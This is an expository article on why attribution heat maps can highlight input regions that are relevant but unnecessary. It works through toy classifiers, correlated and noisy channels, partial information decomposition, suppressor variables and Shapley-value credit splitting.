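# Redundant Regions in Model Explanations: Why Highlighted Inputs Can Be Relevant but Unnecessary

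## What a highlighted region does and does not tell us

An attribution map gives each part of an input a score meant to show how much that part contributed to one output of a machine-learning model. For an image classifier, the map is usually a heat map laid over the photograph, with the hottest colors marking the highest scores. Words in a sentence, channels of a sensor and passages that a search system retrieves for a chatbot can be scored in the same way. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) defines an attribution method, the procedure that computes the scores, as a function that takes a model and one input and returns a map for that input.

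Heat maps often highlight several parts of an input that each contribute to the model's decision, even though the model would reach the same decision if any one of them were removed. For example, a classifier labels a photograph of two seals on a beach "seal", and the heat map highlights both animals, although either one might have been enough. The map therefore doesn't show that the model needed both seals. If the label stays the same when one seal is covered, that seal may still have contributed to the original decision.

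Much of the confusion comes from the word "important", which can mean either necessary or sufficient for the model's output. *Interpreting Interpretations* (Wang, Mardziel and colleagues, 2020) compared attribution methods for image classifiers and found that some suit the first meaning and others the second, with no method always best for both. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026) makes a related criticism of methods that measure sensitivity, which can give a pixel a high score because a small change to it changes the output a lot, even when the same information appears elsewhere in the image.

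Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, group attribution methods by how they work. Backpropagation methods typically use gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as each input value changes. Activation methods assign weights to the network's internal feature maps, and perturbation methods alter the input and record how the output changes. There is no ground truth for how important a pixel really is, so nobody can simply check whether the resulting maps are correct.

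### Taking a region away

One can remove part of the input and see what happens to the output. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, show that 26 existing explanation methods are versions of this experiment. They trace the idea to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares two cases that are alike except in one circumstance.

A *region* is a part of the input that is kept or removed as a whole. It may be a patch of pixels, a sensor channel, a word or a retrieved passage, and the tester chooses its size. *One Explanation is Not Enough* (Shitole, Li and colleagues, 2020) divides each photograph into a 7 × 7 grid of 49 regions.

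Removing a region from an image usually means replacing it with other content, because most models accept only inputs of a fixed size. The replacement is called the *filler*, perhaps a constant grey or a blurred copy of the image, and the choice of filler can affect the result. Let f(S) be the model's output when the regions in a set S keep their real content and filler replaces everything else. If the filler is drawn at random, f(S) is the average output over many draws, which *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) calls the average restricted prediction.

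The experiment can delete regions from the whole input, which tests what the decision depends on, or start with only filler and restore regions, which tests what is enough to produce the decision. The two procedures can give very different results when regions overlap in what they contribute.

### Three regions, eight cases

A toy classifier makes the difference easy to see. It uses three regions of a photograph: the outline of a face (C) and two eyes (A and B). It outputs "cat" when the face outline is present together with at least one eye, or in logical notation

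f = C and (A or B).

Three regions, each present or removed, allow eight cases.

| Face outline C | Eye A | Eye B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| present | present | present | cat |
| present | present | removed | cat |
| present | removed | present | cat |
| present | removed | removed | not cat |
| removed | present | present | not cat |
| removed | present | removed | not cat |
| removed | removed | present | not cat |
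| removed | removed | removed | not cat |

A region is *relevant* if its presence changes the output for at least one combination of the other regions. Eye A is relevant because, when C is present and B is absent, the output is "cat" with A and "not cat" without it. Eye B is relevant for the same reason, and C is relevant because its presence changes the output whenever an eye is present. A map that highlights all three regions is therefore correct about relevance.

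A region is *necessary* if removing it while keeping everything else changes the decision. If we start from the top row and remove only A or only B, the output is still "cat". Removing only C changes the output, so C is necessary and the eyes are not.

A set of regions is *sufficient* if the model makes the same decision when everything else is removed. It is a *minimal sufficient set* if removing any one of its regions makes it insufficient. The table has two minimal sufficient sets, {A, C} and {B, C}. The full set {A, B, C} is also sufficient, but it includes one more eye than is needed for sufficiency. This makes it an *over-complete explanation*, meaning a highlighted set that is sufficient but contains regions that could be removed without losing sufficiency. An ordinary heat map does not show that one of the eyes is unnecessary.

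The last definition concerns joint removal. A *minimal removal set* is a smallest group of regions whose joint removal changes the decision, where no part of the group does so alone. One such set is {C}. The other is {A, B}, since losing both eyes destroys the label although losing either one does not. ("Smallest" means here that nothing in the group is superfluous. It does not mean that all such groups have the same size.)

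A removal set has to include at least one region from every minimal sufficient set, because any sufficient set left intact would preserve the label. {C} does this with a single region, and {A, B} does it by taking one eye from each set. Likewise, a sufficient set has to include at least one region from every minimal removal set, so the minimal sets of either kind determine those of the other. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations* credits the general theorem, for classifiers that a logical formula can describe, to Ignatiev and colleagues.

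*Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations* (Huang, Cooper and colleagues, 2022) defines a feature as necessary if it belongs to every minimal sufficient set, relevant if it belongs to at least one, and irrelevant if it belongs to none. For the cat classifier, these definitions give the same results as the table. In one of the paper's examples, the output is 1 when at least two of the first three inputs are 1, and a fourth input has no effect. When all four inputs are 1, any two of the first three are sufficient for that output. All three are therefore relevant, but none is necessary. An explanation can thus consist entirely of regions that could each be removed on their own without changing the output.

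Necessity also takes far less computation to check than relevance, because it requires only one removal. A region is relevant if it matters in at least one combination of the other regions, and on a grid of 49 patches the other 48 allow 2⁴⁸ combinations, about 281 trillion. Some models allow faster checks, but Huang and colleagues prove that checking relevance is NP-hard (roughly, no fast general procedure is known or expected) even for monotonic classifiers, in which raising an input value never lowers the output class.

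### The same pattern in real photographs

Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, draw a similar distinction for images between the smallest region that alone allows a confident classification and the smallest region whose removal prevents one. In a photograph of seals, the first region is tiny. It contains mostly the whiskers and part of the face of one seal, yet the classifier still gives "seal" more than 90% confidence. The second region is much larger because it must cover all the evidence for seals. In the cat example, every sufficient set contains C, so removing any sufficient set also removes the label. The sufficient regions in the seal photograph have no such common part, so removing the one seal still leaves enough evidence for the label.

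In another example, Shitole and colleagues found three different regions of a goldfinch photograph that each led the same network to answer "goldfinch" with high confidence. Two standard heat maps of the photograph did not show this. Real classifiers output graded confidence, so the definitions need a threshold. Shitole and colleagues count a region as sufficient when it alone produces at least 90% of the confidence that the whole image produces.

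In the cat example, restoring a region never turns "cat" into "not cat", but a real classifier can lose a label when more of the image is restored. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) includes a photograph that the standard network ResNet50 classifies as a ladybug. A small set of its pixels is sufficient for that label, but adding at most 20 more pixels from the same photograph changes the output to "eft", a young newt. A sufficient set can therefore be part of a larger set that is not sufficient, and with a fixed filler, the exact correspondence between sufficient sets and removal sets can fail.

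Huang and colleagues avoid this by requiring the decision to hold whatever values the other features take, so adding features to a sufficient set never makes it insufficient. This guarantee is hard to compute, and Kelly and Chockler argue that the methods for doing so need assumptions, such as monotonicity, that image classifiers do not meet. So when a region of a photograph is called "sufficient", this nearly always means sufficient with a particular filler for the rest of the image.

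Papers use different names for these sets. Minimal sufficient sets are also called "abductive explanations" or "prime implicants", and minimal removal sets are also called "contrastive explanations". Kelly and Chockler call a minimal removal set a "necessary explanation". In that usage, {A, B} is a necessary explanation of "cat", even though neither eye is necessary on its own.

### Redundant, synergistic, irrelevant

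The eyes are *interchangeable* because the classifier needs only one of them, and the second adds nothing. Synergy is the opposite relation, in which neither region helps unless both are present. Shamail and McWhite (2025), in *A General Algorithm for Detecting Higher-Order Interactions via Random Sequential Additions*, distinguish the two by adding features to a model in random order and recording how much each addition improves its predictions. In a redundant pair, whichever feature is added first produces nearly all of the improvement, while in a synergistic pair the improvement comes only when the second is added.

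When C is present, adding either eye changes the cat classifier's output from "not cat" to "cat", and adding the other eye then has no effect. If the rule were C and A and B, the first eye would have no effect and the second would change the output to "cat".

A small calculation expresses the contrast as a number. Score "cat" as 1 and "not cat" as 0, hold the remaining regions fixed, and for any pair compute

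f(both) − f(first only) − f(second only) + f(neither).

For the two eyes, with C present, this difference is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, and a negative value indicates redundancy. For the face outline and eye A, with B absent, it is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1, which indicates synergy. Eye A is therefore redundant with the other eye but synergistic with the face outline. Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, apply this difference to prediction losses and look for its extremes over all settings of the remaining regions. Those settings matter because A becomes necessary when B is covered.

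Removing one region at a time, or computing a gradient, can make a redundant region look irrelevant. Suppose the photograph has a fourth region D, a patch of wallpaper that the classifier ignores. Removing D alone leaves the output at "cat", and so does removing A alone. The two regions differ only once B is gone, when removing A changes the output and removing D still does not. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, illustrate the problem with a tiny network whose two inputs saturate its output. With both inputs on, switching either one off changes nothing, and the gradient is zero for both.

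A method can also highlight a region that had no effect on the model's output. Rao and colleagues placed four images in a grid and rebuilt the network so that an image in one corner could not affect the score for an image in another. Some methods still highlighted the first image when explaining that score. A highlight is therefore a method's estimate, and whether the region is relevant at all needs a separate check.

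The term "redundant" can also mislead. *Additive Models Explained* (2025) calls a feature redundant when changing it does not alter the output for any input. That definition covers the wallpaper, which never affects the output, but not the eye, which is relevant but unnecessary.

### Why one heat map cannot express "or"

A heat map gives each region one number, but "A or B" describes a relationship between two regions. Suppose A and B are the two eyes and C is a third region. Any method that treats the eyes alike will give them equal scores whether the rule is "C and (A or B)" or "C and A and B", and a map that highlights all three regions fits both rules. Covering one eye changes the label only under the second rule, a difference that someone might want to predict from the map.

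Reading the scores a, b and c as numbers that should add up to the output for whichever regions remain does not help much. The rows with the outline and one eye require a + c = 1 and b + c = 1, and the top row requires a + b + c = 1, so a = b = 0 and c = 1. But then the face outline alone should produce "cat", and the table shows that it does not, so no three scores fit every row. The same assignment is also the closest fit by total error over the eight rows, and it gives both eyes a score of zero.

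*Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu et al., 2023) proves a general result of this kind for models that add up one contribution per feature to get their output. Its test function is a sum of two products that share some factors. The smallest case, AC + BC, is very nearly the cat classifier. The paper derives a lower bound on the total error of any such model, and the computed bounds grow exponentially with the number of features. Scoring groups of features can bring the error to zero. The cat classifier needs three groups: +1 for {A, C}, +1 for {B, C}, and −1 for {A, B, C}, so that a cat with both eyes visible still scores 1.

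Scores for pairs are a natural compromise, but they also have limits. Aghilar and colleagues prove that the usual signed pair scores fail when the output depends on whether an odd number of three inputs are on. Some of these scores are zero for every pair, and others spread the three-way effect over pairs that have no effect of their own. The failure is exact, but they show it only for this small case and do not claim that it holds for every model.

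Shitole and colleagues propose writing the explanation as a logical expression that joins several "and" clauses with "or". For the cat classifier, this gives (A and C) or (B and C), which lists the minimal sufficient sets.

The "or" in this example is part of the classifier's rule, but photographs of cats also contain overlapping information, since one eye usually gives an observer much the same information as the other. *Data redundancy* is this overlap in the information that regions carry about the target, regardless of how a model uses it. *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (Williams and Beer, 2010) measures it as the minimum information that any one source provides about each possible outcome, averaged over the outcomes. *Model redundancy* is a model's ability to reach its output from any of several regions. A classifier that had learned to use only the left eye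 would lack model redundancy, no matter how informative the right eye was.

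## How correlated inputs and training produce redundant regions

Most inputs record the same thing more than once. Neighboring pixels usually show the same surface, so the color of one is a good guess at the color of the next. A change in lighting moves the red, green and blue values together, and a grey photograph in a color format has three identical channels. Satellite cameras measure reflected light in many narrow spectral bands, and adjacent bands tend to rise and fall together. A model that takes several consecutive video frames as input receives the still background in each one. In an electrocardiogram, neighboring chest electrodes pick up the same heartbeat from slightly different angles. Limb lead II equals lead I plus lead III, so any two of these leads determine the third.

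All of this is data redundancy, which doesn't determine whether a trained model will use one copy of the information or several, because many different models can fit overlapping inputs equally well. The resulting model depends on the training procedure, and a linear model with two channels can show how.

### A duplicated channel

Suppose one sensor reading x reaches the model twice, as x₁ = x and x₂ = x, and the target is x itself. A linear model predicts

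w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ = (w₁ + w₂)x,

so every pair of weights that sums to 1 is perfect. The pairs (½, ½), (1, 0) and (2, −1) all qualify, and more data won't separate them as long as the channels agree. Removing a channel does. With x = 1 and zero as the filler, the outputs are as follows.

| Weights | Both channels present | Channel 1 removed | Channel 2 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| (½, ½) | 1 | ½ | ½ |
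| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (2, −1) | 1 | −1 | 2 |

If the model raises an alarm when its output exceeds 0.3, the even split keeps the alarm on after the loss of either channel but not both, so the channels are interchangeable. Under (1, 0) and (2, −1), channel 1 is necessary. If the threshold is 0.6 instead, the even split makes both channels necessary, because half the signal is not enough. Spreading weight over two copies therefore protects the decision less than the cat classifier's "or" rule does. It halves the drop in output from losing one copy, but the decision stays the same only if the remaining output still exceeds the threshold.

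Ridge regression is a standard way of choosing among the pairs. It adds a penalty λ(w₁² + w₂²) to the squared error. Because

w₁² + w₂² = ½(w₁ + w₂)² + ½(w₁ − w₂)²,

the cheapest way to reach any given sum is to make the weights equal. The penalty also shrinks the sum a little: if x has a mean square of 1, each weight comes out at 1/(2 + λ). Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, prove that identical inputs get identical weights under any strictly convex penalty, meaning one whose cost curve has no straight stretches. They also cover inputs that are merely similar. For standardized inputs with correlation ρ and weights of the same sign, the gap between the two weights is at most √(2(1 − ρ))/λ₂, where λ₂ is the strength of the ridge part of the penalty and the unit is the summed absolute size of the target. The square root is about 0.45 at a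 correlation of 0.9 and 0.14 at 0.99, so the closer the copies, the more even the split.

Gradient descent can produce the same split without a penalty. Both weights multiply the same x, so each training step changes them by the same amount. Weights that start at zero stay equal and end at (½, ½), while weights that start at (0.6, 0) keep their difference and end at (0.8, 0.2). According to *Deep learning* (2021), gradient descent on a linear model with squared error reaches the perfect fit nearest to the starting weights, which is the one with the smallest sum of squared weights when they start at zero. A small ridge penalty removes this dependence on the starting weights, as *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) shows, and leaves the weights within a distance proportional to λ of the smallest solution.

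The lasso penalizes |w₁| + |w₂| instead, so it has no unique solution for a duplicated channel. The pairs (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0.3, 0.7) all incur the same penalty. The lasso rules out only pairs with opposite signs, such as (2, −1), whose penalty is three times as large. *The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness* (Tibshirani, 2012) proves that all lasso solutions for the same data and penalty produce the same fitted values and never give the same variable opposite signs. The solutions can still keep different variables. In an example with five observations and ten variables, two algorithms returned equally good solutions, one with four variables and the other with three, so whether the fourth variable looked important depended on the algorithm.

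Such ties have probability zero when the inputs come from a continuous distribution. But Zou and Hastie point out that the lasso tends to keep one variable from a group of highly correlated ones, and that the choice is arbitrary. Their motivating case is genetic data with thousands of genes and often fewer than 100 samples, where genes in the same biological pathway can be highly correlated. A lasso model of such data may use one gene and leave out others that carry nearly the same information.

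An attribution map inherits these choices. If each channel's score is its weight times its value, the even split lights up both channels equally and (1, 0) lights up only the first, although the data are the same. (Shapley values, which average a region's effect over all orders of adding regions, can even give half the credit to a copy with zero weight, if the filler for a missing channel comes from the one that remains.)

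### A noisy copy

Two channels that measure the same quantity with separate errors are more common than exact copies. Let the signal z have mean 0 and variance 1, and let the channels be x₁ = z + e₁ and x₂ = z + e₂. The errors are independent of the signal and of each other, and each has variance s.

With channel 1 alone, the estimate wx₁ has an expected squared error of (1 − w)² + w²s. This is smallest at w = 1/(1 + s), where it equals s/(1 + s). With both channels, the best estimate weights them equally, and their average behaves like a single channel with error variance s/2. Putting s/2 in place of s gives

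(s/2)/(1 + s/2) = s/(2 + s).

At s = 1, the second channel lowers the error from 0.50 to 0.33. A third lowers it to 0.25 and a fourth to 0.20, so each further copy helps less.

The second channel can still be unnecessary for a decision. Suppose the model only has to report whether z is positive. At s = 1 its estimate is (x₁ + x₂)/3, so readings of 1.2 and 0.9 give 0.7. Replacing channel 2 with zero gives 0.4, which is still positive. If the signal and the errors follow normal distributions, removing channel 2 changes the sign on one input in six. (The correlation between x₁ and x₁ + x₂ is √3/2, the cosine of 30 degrees, and the chance that their signs differ is 30/180.) On the other five-sixths of inputs, channel 2 would appear unnecessary in a removal test, even though it cuts the average error by a third.

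The same test also combines two kinds of loss, one from missing information and one from using weights fitted to two channels. After the removal, the fitted model still gives channel 1 a weight of ⅓, and its error is 0.56. A model fitted to channel 1 alone would use a weight of ½ and have an error of 0.50, so the unadjusted weight accounts for 0.06 of the increase in error.

A second channel helps less when its errors are correlated with those of the first. If the two errors have correlation r, the error of the best estimate is s(1 + r)/(2 + s(1 + r)). At s = 1, this is 0.43 for r = 0.5 and 0.50 for r = 1, where the second channel is an exact copy of the first. Neighboring electrodes that pick up the same electrical interference fall somewhere in this range.

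### Strong and weak relevance

Research on feature selection, the problem of choosing which inputs to give a learning algorithm, has older terms that distinguish exact copies from noisy ones. *Irrelevant Features and the Subset Selection Problem* (John, Kohavi and Pfleger, 1994) defines a feature as *strongly relevant* if its value can change the probability of the label even when every other feature is known. A feature is *weakly relevant* if it fails this test but would pass if some smaller set of features were known instead. Two exact copies of a useful signal are both weakly relevant, while two noisy copies are both strongly relevant because each improves the estimate even when the other is known.

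"Irrelevant Features and the Subset Selection Problem" uses a main example with five binary features. X₄ is always the opposite of X₂, and X₅ is always the opposite of X₃. The label is 1 exactly when X₁ and X₂ differ, so a learner needs X₁ and either X₂ or X₄, but not X₃ or X₅. Four earlier definitions of relevance give the wrong result here. Only X₁ is relevant under two of them, every feature is relevant under the third, and none is under the fourth. The paper instead separates strong from weak relevance, which makes X₁ strongly relevant, X₂ and X₄ weakly relevant, and X₃ and X₅ irrelevant. Similar redundancy occurs in practice. A common way to feed a color with four possible values to a neural network is to use four yes-or-no inputs, and any three of those determine the fourth.

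The *Markov blanket* describes the same structure in terms of sets. A Markov blanket of the label is a set of features that, once known, leaves no more information about the label in the other features. In the five-feature example, the smallest blankets are {X₁, X₂} and {X₁, X₄}. Strongly relevant features belong to every blanket, much as necessary regions belong to every minimal sufficient set. But because a blanket depends only on the data and a sufficient set depends on a particular model, X₄ is weakly relevant in the data but irrelevant to a model that has learned to use X₂ instead.

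A learning algorithm may also use a redundant feature before the ones that determine the label. John and colleagues built a problem in which four features determine the label exactly by the rule (A₀ and A₁) or (B₀ and B₁), and a fifth matches the label 75% of the time. The fifth adds no information once the four are known. Standard decision-tree algorithms still split on it first, because no other single feature predicts the label as well on its own, and this produced worse trees. Removing features one at a time, and keeping only the removals that helped, lowered the error from 18.8% to 0%.

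Searching for the smallest sufficient set of features does not solve the problem. John and colleagues note that in a medical data set, such a search would select the patient's social security number, which identifies every diagnosis in the training data but does not help predict diagnoses for new patients.

### Unique, redundant and synergistic information

Strong and weak relevance are yes-or-no labels, and saying how much two regions overlap takes a number. The usual starting point is mutual information, written I(X; Y), which is the average reduction in uncertainty about a target Y from knowing a source X. Williams and Beer's scheme, *partial information decomposition*, splits the information from two sources into four parts. U₁ and U₂ are *unique* to one source, R is *redundant* because either source provides it, and S is *synergistic* because only the combination provides it:

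I(X₁; Y) = R + U₁

I(X₂; Y) = R + U₂

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S.

Williams and Beer illustrate pure redundancy and pure synergy with binary variables. If the target is a fair coin flip and both sources are copies of it, each source provides 1 bit of information about the target, and the two together still provide 1 bit, all of it redundant. If the target is the exclusive-or of two independent fair flips (1 when they differ, 0 when they match), neither flip alone provides any information about the target, but the two together provide 1 bit, all of it synergistic.

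The three equations have four unknowns. Adding the first two and subtracting the third gives R − S, so ordinary information theory determines the difference between redundancy and synergy but not the value of either.

| Sources and target | X₁ alone | X₂ alone | Both | R − S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of one flip; target is that flip | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two independent flips; target is their exclusive-or | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
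| Two independent flips; target is the pair | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| A shared flip plus a private flip each; target is the shared flip and the exclusive-or of the private ones | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The last two rows have identical entries. In one, the sources seem to have nothing in common, and in the other, they share one bit and provide another when combined. A measure of redundancy needs a further principle to tell the two rows apart, and researchers have not agreed on one.

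Their dispute began with the third row, to which Williams and Beer's minimum-based measure assigns 1 bit of redundancy because either source always cuts the possible outcomes from four to two, which is worth 1 bit. Harder and colleagues objected that the sources provide equal amounts of different information. *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) proposes a replacement for two sources, based on the *identity axiom*. Under this axiom, the information two sources share about the pair they form equals the information they provide about each other, which is zero for independent flips. However, *On extractable shared information* (2017) mentions a game-theory example in which independent sources do share some information, though it considers a full bit too much.

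With three sources, the identity axiom leads to a contradiction. Let X₁ and X₂ be independent coin flips, let X₃ be their exclusive-or, and let the target be all three values, which together amount to 2 bits. Any two sources are independent and determine the whole target, so by the axiom no two of them share any information. But X₂ and X₃ together determine X₁, so the pair also provides the 1 bit that X₁ provides. That bit is redundant between X₁ and the pair, but none of it is shared between single sources. The same holds for X₂ and for X₃, each paired with the other two sources, so the decomposition contains three separate parts of 1 bit each. The total is only 2 bits, so some other part must be negative. Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, report that most of the field's impossibility results use this example. They suggest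 that the problem comes from redundancy that exists among all three sources but not between any two.

Giving up the identity axiom doesn't solve the problem. *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues, 2025) proves that the parts of a decomposition cannot all satisfy three ordinary properties of information: (1) no part is negative, (2) relabeling the outcomes changes nothing, and (3) the information about a compound target is the sum of what the sources provide about its first component and what they then add about the second. *Partial Information Decomposition When Some Sources Are Known* (2026) finds a similar conflict when both sources gain the same context. In its counterexample, nonnegative parts require at least 0.123 bits of redundancy before the context is added and no less afterwards, but a chain rule for the sources requires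 zero afterwards.

Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 approaches to measuring redundancy and report no consensus among them. A claim that two image regions share 0.4 bits of information about a label therefore means little without the name of the measure used. The difference between redundancy and synergy, R − S, does not depend on this choice, but it can be zero even when redundancy is large, if synergy is equally large.

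### Several features for one class

Parts of a photograph are also often redundant even though they look different. Either the headlights or the wheels, for example, can identify a car. In *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) use the term *multi-view* for data in which each class has several features, any one of which is enough for a correct answer. Most images of the class show all the features, but some, such as a photo of a car taken from straight ahead, show only a few.

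They explain the effect on training with a thought experiment in which two classes have two features each. In 80% of the images both features of the correct class are visible, in 10% only the first, and in 10% only the second. A neural network quickly learns one feature per class, which is enough to classify 90% of the training images correctly. Those images then contribute almost nothing to further weight changes. The remaining 10% are too few to teach the second feature, so the network fits them by memorizing their noise. It ends with 100% accuracy on the training images and 90% on new ones.

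This is the opposite of what happened with the duplicated channel, where gradient descent spread the weight evenly. The difference comes partly from the network's activation function, which turns each unit's input into an output. Allen-Zhu and Li analyze one that rises like the fourth power of its input near zero, so its slope grows like the cube. If random starting weights make a unit respond twice as strongly to headlights as to wheels, its response to headlights at first grows about eight times as fast. Small random differences in the starting weights therefore determine which feature the network learns, and a second network with different starting weights may learn the wheels.

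They prove that this happens for nearly every class when a two-layer network is trained on many classes with two features each. If a share μ of images shows only one feature clearly, a single network misclassifies between 0.49μ and 0.51μ of new images. Averaging several independently trained networks removes nearly all of these errors, because together the networks have learned both features.

A single network can also learn the second feature through knowledge distillation, which trains it to match the graded outputs of the averaged networks. Some cars have headlights that look a little like cat eyes, so the averaged networks give these cars a small "cat" score. A network that recognizes cats only by their ears would not produce that score, and has to learn to detect eyes to match it. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, single ResNet-34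 networks averaged 71.7% accuracy, ten of them together reached 76.9%, and a network distilled from the ten reached 73.7%.

Their evidence that real images have this structure is less direct. Heat maps for ten independently trained networks marked different parts of the same cars. The researchers also retrained the later layers of networks on a fraction of the channels from an earlier layer. In one case, keeping an eighth of the channels lowered a single network's accuracy from 76.1% to 70.8%, but an ensemble's only from 80.3% to 78.8%. This fits the multi-view account, although the channels are signals inside the network, not regions of a photograph.

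An ordinary network can rely on more than one region per image. The theorem assumes two features per class for simplicity, and Allen-Zhu and Li note that with more features a network learns some subset of them. Kawano, Kutsuna and Sano (2024), in *How many views does your deep neural network use for prediction?*, found six separate regions of one cat photograph, including each ear and the stripes on the body. Any one of these regions was enough for a single ResNet-101 to give the same label. So data redundancy can become model redundancy without an ensemble, but training doesn't guarantee that all of it will.

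### Suppressor variables

Two channels can also be strongly correlated, and both carry weight in the model, without being redundant. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, give a minimal example. The target z is either −1 or 1. The first channel measures it with added noise, x₁ = z + n, and the second measures only the noise, x₂ = n. The second channel says nothing about the target, and a model that used it alone would do no better than chance. But the weights (1, −1) give

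x₁ − x₂ = z + n − n = z,

which is exactly right every time. Channel 2 is a *suppressor*, an input that is independent of the target and improves the prediction by canceling noise in another input.

Noisy copies share the signal but have separate noise, whereas a channel and its suppressor share the noise and only one of them has the signal. Both pairs are correlated, so correlation between regions doesn't show which case applies, but removing a region can. If z = 1 and n = −1.5, channel 1 is −0.5, channel 2 is −1.5, and the model's output is 1. Replacing channel 2 with zero changes the output to −0.5 and flips the decision. The suppressor is therefore necessary on this input, and it is strongly relevant in John and colleagues' sense. It provides no information alone, so it has none to share with channel 1. As long as no part of the decomposition is negative, the redundancy between them is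 zero and everything the suppressor adds is synergy.

Wilming and colleagues worked out how common explanation methods treat a suppressor in a slightly more general model, where the noise in the two channels is only partly correlated. The gradient gives the suppressor a nonzero score, as do pixel flipping, which removes a feature and measures the added error, and permutation importance, which shuffles the feature's values across examples. The linear activation pattern, which scores each input by its covariance with the model's output, gives it a score of zero.

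Whether those nonzero scores are mistakes depends on what the map is for. Wilming and colleagues propose that a feature should count as important only if it has a statistical association with the target. That suits a scientist who wants to use the model to learn about the world. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) points out that an explanation may suggest changing a suppressor to get a different outcome, even though changing it would not affect the real target. But the criterion is too strict for explaining the model's own computation. Both inputs of an exclusive-or would count as unimportant, because each alone is independent of the target, and nothing would be left to explain the output.

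It is unclear how often suppressors matter in practice. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) describes the effect as hard to estimate and likely to vary between fields. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) looked for it in photographs of cats and dogs, some of which had a translucent watermark. In one training set, the watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, which made it a clue to the label. In another, it appeared on half of each, so it carried no information about the label but could act as a suppressor where it overlapped the animal. A third set had no watermarks.

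The networks learned different things. Those trained with the informative watermark scored 0.92 on similar images but 0.79 once the watermark no longer correlated with the label (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Yet all five attribution methods highlighted the watermark in every condition, even for networks trained without one. The watermark's presence in the test image explained more than 45% of the variation in how much importance the marked area received, while its link to the label during training explained at most 3%. The maps also looked much like the output of a simple edge detector, which uses no trained model.

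## How attribution methods divide credit between interchangeable regions

Even an attribution method that responds to the trained model needs a rule for dividing credit when one region can substitute for another. Common methods use different rules, so they can produce different maps for the same model and photograph. The cat classifier, f = C and (A or B), is small enough to work through by hand. The scores below are listed in the order A (first eye), B (second eye), C (face outline), for a photograph in which all three are visible.

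### One removal or every order

*Leave-one-out* scores a region by how much the output drops when that region alone is missing. If N is the set of all regions, the score of region i is

f(N) − f(N without i).

Removing either eye alone leaves the label at "cat", but removing the outline changes it, so each eye scores 0 and the outline scores 1. This method gives a region 1 if it is necessary and 0 if it isn't, so the eyes get the same score as the wallpaper, which the classifier doesn't use.

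The *Shapley value*, which comes from game theory, measures what a region adds in every context, not only when all the other regions are already present. The calculation starts with only filler, adds the regions one at a time, and records how much each one changes the output. A region's score is the average change it causes over all possible orders, of which there are six for three regions.

| Order of adding | A adds | B adds | C adds |
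|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C, A, B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |

An eye earns credit only when it arrives after the outline and before the other eye. The same average can be written as a sum over sets. With n regions in total,

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [f(S with i) − f(S)],

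where S runs over every set of the other regions. For eye A, only S = {C} contributes, with weight 1! × 1! / 3! = 1/6. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) describes the Shapley value as a weighted average of leave-one-out scores over all the smaller sets of features. (The value of f(S) depends on the filler, and "marginal" and "conditional" Shapley values differ in how they draw it.)

The wallpaper adds nothing in any order and scores 0, so the Shapley value distinguishes it from the eyes. If adding a region never lowers the output, a region is relevant if and only if its Shapley value is positive. Otherwise, contributions can cancel. Suppose an image contains two regions, and the output is 1 when exactly one of them is present and 0 otherwise. Each region adds 1 if it comes first and subtracts 1 if it comes second, so both score 0 although both are relevant.

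A positive score also does not show whether a region is redundant. Two regions each score 1/2 under the rule "A or B", where whichever comes first adds 1, and under "A and B", where whichever comes second adds 1. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) uses the "or" case to prove that Shapley values cannot detect redundancy. Its proof uses two whole models with identical outputs in place of regions, and each gets half the credit although either could be dropped without loss.

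Enouen and Liu (2025), in *INSTASHAP*, trace the problem to how the Shapley value treats interactions. Any function of present and absent regions can be written as a sum of contributions from groups of regions, and the Shapley value splits each group's contribution evenly among its members. The cat classifier has three groups (+1 for {A, C}, +1 for {B, C} and −1 for {A, B, C}), so eye A gets 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6 and outline C gets 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3. Nobody can recover the groups from the three regions' totals.

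Enouen and Liu suggest checking Shapley values by training an additive model, which sums a separate function of each feature, on the same data. If the additive model is as accurate as the original, the Shapley values probably leave out little. If it is much less accurate, as in their bird classification experiment, interactions between features matter and the Shapley values are less trustworthy.

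The scores sum to the output, a property called *completeness* or efficiency. Weiss Haddad, Barkan and colleagues argue in *Soft Local Completeness* (2025) that this guarantees very little, because anyone can take a map that scores every region equally and rescale it to the right total. A stricter requirement is that when part of the image is covered, the scores of the visible regions still sum to the output. The cat's Shapley values fail this requirement. They give 2/3 for the outline alone and 1/3 for the two eyes alone, but the true output is 0 in both cases.

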